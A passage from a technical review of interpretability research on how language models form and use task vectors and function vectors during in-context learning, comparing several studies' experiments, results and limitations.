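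The low values for unnatural tasks are weaker evidence for a separate mechanism than they seem, because the subspace comes from 12 particular tasks and a thirteenth ordinary task might also lie mostly outside it. Recomputing the subspace with one ordinary task left out at a time would show whether unnatural tasks lie further outside it than the omitted task does. Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from language models as observational, since they did not steer these models as they had steered the small ones.

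### Accumulating evidence about a persona

A second experiment by Yan and colleagues is closer to the Markov-chain setting, because the evidence consists of many samples from one source. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements from one of three personas, characterised by psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness, followed by a request for another statement. They expressed the hidden state at the end of the request as a mixture of the three personas' task means, with weights that sum to one.

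| Statements of the psychopathy persona | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| $R^2$ of the mixture | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The other two personas gave similar results, and so did Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment's setup partly determines the start and end of the curve, so the gradual rise between them is the informative part. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so each weight must be 1/3. The task means come from prompts with 128 statements, so another prompt of that length from the same persona should have a weight near 1.

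Yan and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's belief about the persona, but another of their results looks more like an average than a posterior. When they mixed psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32, the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the list, with a correlation of 0.985. Suppose each statement is only twice as likely to come from its own persona as from the other. If a single persona wrote a list with 24 statements typical of one persona and 8 typical of the other, the odds would be $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, to 1 in favour of the more frequent persona. A posterior over single personas would therefore give that persona a weight close to 1, not near 0.75.

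A plain average over the statements doesn't fully fit either, because its expected value would be the same for 4 statements as for 64. The mismatch may arise because the average also includes the prompt's fixed text, whose share shrinks as the list grows. Yan and colleagues note that a single attention layer could compute a pooled summary of such a list, since the order of the statements doesn't matter. In Qwen, the personas were already well separated after the first layer, which fits this suggestion but doesn't show that the layer averages.

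### Present throughout the prompt, transferable at a few tokens

The small Markov network forms a pooled vector at every position, but language models seem to form transferable task vectors much more selectively. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated Hendel and colleagues' test at different tokens in three Gemma 3 models. Their prompts labelled each query "Q:" and each answer "A:".

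The vector at the colon just before the answer transferred the task well, and more examples improved the transfer. Vectors from the other labels and from line breaks barely transferred most tasks. Yet a linear probe on any of these tokens identified which of 14 tasks the prompt contained with almost perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary explain some of this accuracy, but it stayed high among tasks that shared a vocabulary.

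This result is evidence against the model updating a running summary and keeping it available throughout the prompt, but not against pooling. The Markov network has to predict the next state at every position, whereas a model given a prompt with examples needs the task information mainly just before an answer. At that point, attention can compute a new average from information stored at earlier tokens.

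Li and colleagues also found tasks that a single vector could not transfer. In two of the 14 tasks, the model had to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words, and even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the ordinary accuracy. When a prompt required several different operations in a row, the vector before the first answer usually supported only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers.

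### Tasks that need more than one vector

*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) reached a similar conclusion on a much larger collection of 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input–output pairs. In Llama-3-8B, task vectors worked best at an intermediate layer, around the 15th, and how well they worked depended strongly on the type of task. Complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

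Dong and colleagues found a related weakness in two-way tasks, where their rank limit predicts that a single vector will fail. With no examples in the prompt, inserting a task vector gave an average accuracy of 42% on these tasks, compared with 62% to 85% on four other task groups.

Fixed vectors may also fail because adding one doesn't scale down the rest of the head's output, as examples do. In the formula $u = w u' + b$, examples add $b$ and multiply $u'$ by $w$. If three quarters of a head's attention goes to the examples, $w$ is 0.25. Adding only $b$ to a prompt without examples therefore leaves $u'$ at four times the strength it would have with them.

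Xiong and colleagues therefore averaged $w$ and $b$ over several prompts and applied both to new prompts without examples. They tested four Llama and Qwen models on eight tasks, including translation, capitalisation, mathematics and science questions. Their method was more accurate than earlier fixed-vector methods in nearly every case where examples helped. On simple tasks, such as capitalisation, the older task vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples. Xiong and colleagues' method is approximate because $u'$ comes from a run in which the examples have already influenced earlier layers.

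They also found that only a few layers and positions are important, and that these differ between tasks. A researcher who always takes the vector from the same place may therefore miss part of the information.

### The same concept in another format

A task vector could represent an abstract relation, such as "opposite of", or the particular behaviour that a prompt requires. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's function vectors also worked with 20 other prompt templates. On prompts without examples, average accuracy was 40.0% with these templates and 57.5% with the original. But the other templates changed only the labels and separators around the words.

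Opiełka and colleagues made larger changes to the prompts, presenting seven concepts as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same concept, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way across formats. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether prompts about the same concept gave more similar outputs than prompts about different concepts. They called the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models tested, none of the five best heads for concept vectors were among the five best for function vectors. The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

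For example, when a prompt mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured a French translation.

| Source of the inserted vector | Function vector mainly raises | Concept vector mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" | "sweet" |
| Open questions in French | beginnings of French antonyms | "sweet" |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket | "sweet" |

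Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats but weaker, and did very little in prompts without examples. This makes sense if function vectors help specify the output. A multiple-choice question requires a different kind of answer from an open one, so a vector that causes the right answer has to reflect the format as well as the task. The Markov network has only one format, so this difference can't appear there.

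### What happens after the vector

These studies show more about how a task vector forms than about how later layers use it. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted in late layers. They infer that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations in later layers instead of pushing the output directly towards certain words.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* studied this stage in OLMo-2 models that received written instructions instead of examples. It took hidden states from the last token of an instruction and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the query. Although a linear probe can tell the tasks apart almost perfectly, the effects of these vectors were not additive. Inserting the states from two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that later tokens attend to the instruction at several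 layers, so inserting the state from one layer supplies only part of the information they use.

The study also followed the strongest attention paths from the instruction to the answer. Different instructions used similar heads in the early layers and different heads later, and the study therefore describes instruction vectors as "circuit selectors". Decoding is simpler in the Markov network, where a single MLP performs most of it.

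None of these studies traces an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder together in a large model. Bakalova and colleagues and Wang and colleagues come closest, because they follow information from individual examples to the function vector and show that the examples' contributions combine almost additively. They don't identify how the model computes a contribution from an input and its output, or an answer from the function vector and the query.
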